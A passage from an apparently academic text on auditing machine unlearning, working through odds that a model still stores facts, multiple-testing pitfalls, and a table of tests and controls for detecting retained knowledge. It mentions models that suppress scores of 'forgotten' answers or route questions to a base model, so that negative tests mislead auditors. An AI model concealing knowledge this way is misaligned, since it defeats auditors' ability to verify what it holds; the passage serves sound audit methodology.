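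Yang and Yeung's counts allow a rough calculation with real data. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that a model lowers the scores of forgotten answers or that it never learned them. A positive test raises the odds that the model is lowering scores to 17 to 1, but this figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single positive reference model. After a negative test, there is still a 39% chance that the facts are there (odds of 28 to 44). For the model that passes questions to the base model, the chance would be 19%. The weight of a negative result therefore depends on how the model hides facts, which an auditor of someone else's model may not know.

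Running more tests doesn't automatically solve this. Suppose an auditor runs five independent tests, each positive on 10% of reference models, and treats any positive as proof of storage. At least one test will be positive on $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, of reference models. The auditor should therefore run the whole set of tests on reference models and count how often at least one is positive.

The table below lists the main tests and the control each one needs. For the tests on models, a positive result means a better score than the reference model's.

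| Test | What it intervenes on | Information it brings in | Control | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | The prompt | Hints in the new wording | The same questions to a reference model | The old wording was a poor cue | These cues don't work |
| Logit lens | Nothing | None about the fact, but a long list of candidates includes lucky guesses | The same list length on a reference model | The answer is in the hidden states | The output matrix can't read the answer at these layers |
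| Trained probe | Nothing | Whatever its training examples reveal | The same probe on a reference model, with separate test facts | The hidden states carry information about the fact | This probe can't read it |
| Steering with the model's own states | Hidden states | Which words in the question matter | The same steering in a reference model | The weights still link the question to the answer | Little, since the question may evoke too weak a response |
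| Steering with another model's states | Hidden states | Possibly the whole answer | A reference model, and a vector made without the test questions | Storage, if the vector can't contain the answer | The model can't use this signal |
| Fine-tuning on other facts | Weights | The question format and any related facts | The same fine-tuning of a reference model | The fact was still in the weights | Loss or deep suppression, if the model can still learn |
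| Quantisation | Weights | None about the fact | Quantisation of a reference model | A small change to the weights hid the fact | Little, since unlearning may have moved the weights too far |
| Reversing an edit without the original weights | Weights | Possibly a general push towards common answers | Facts the model knew and could not have guessed | The network could still produce the old answer | This method can't undo the edit |
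| Light on engram cells | Neurons | Which cells were active during the lesson | Mice that never stored the memory | A learned path from those cells to the behaviour survives | Loss, a blocked path or a memory that now depends on other cells |
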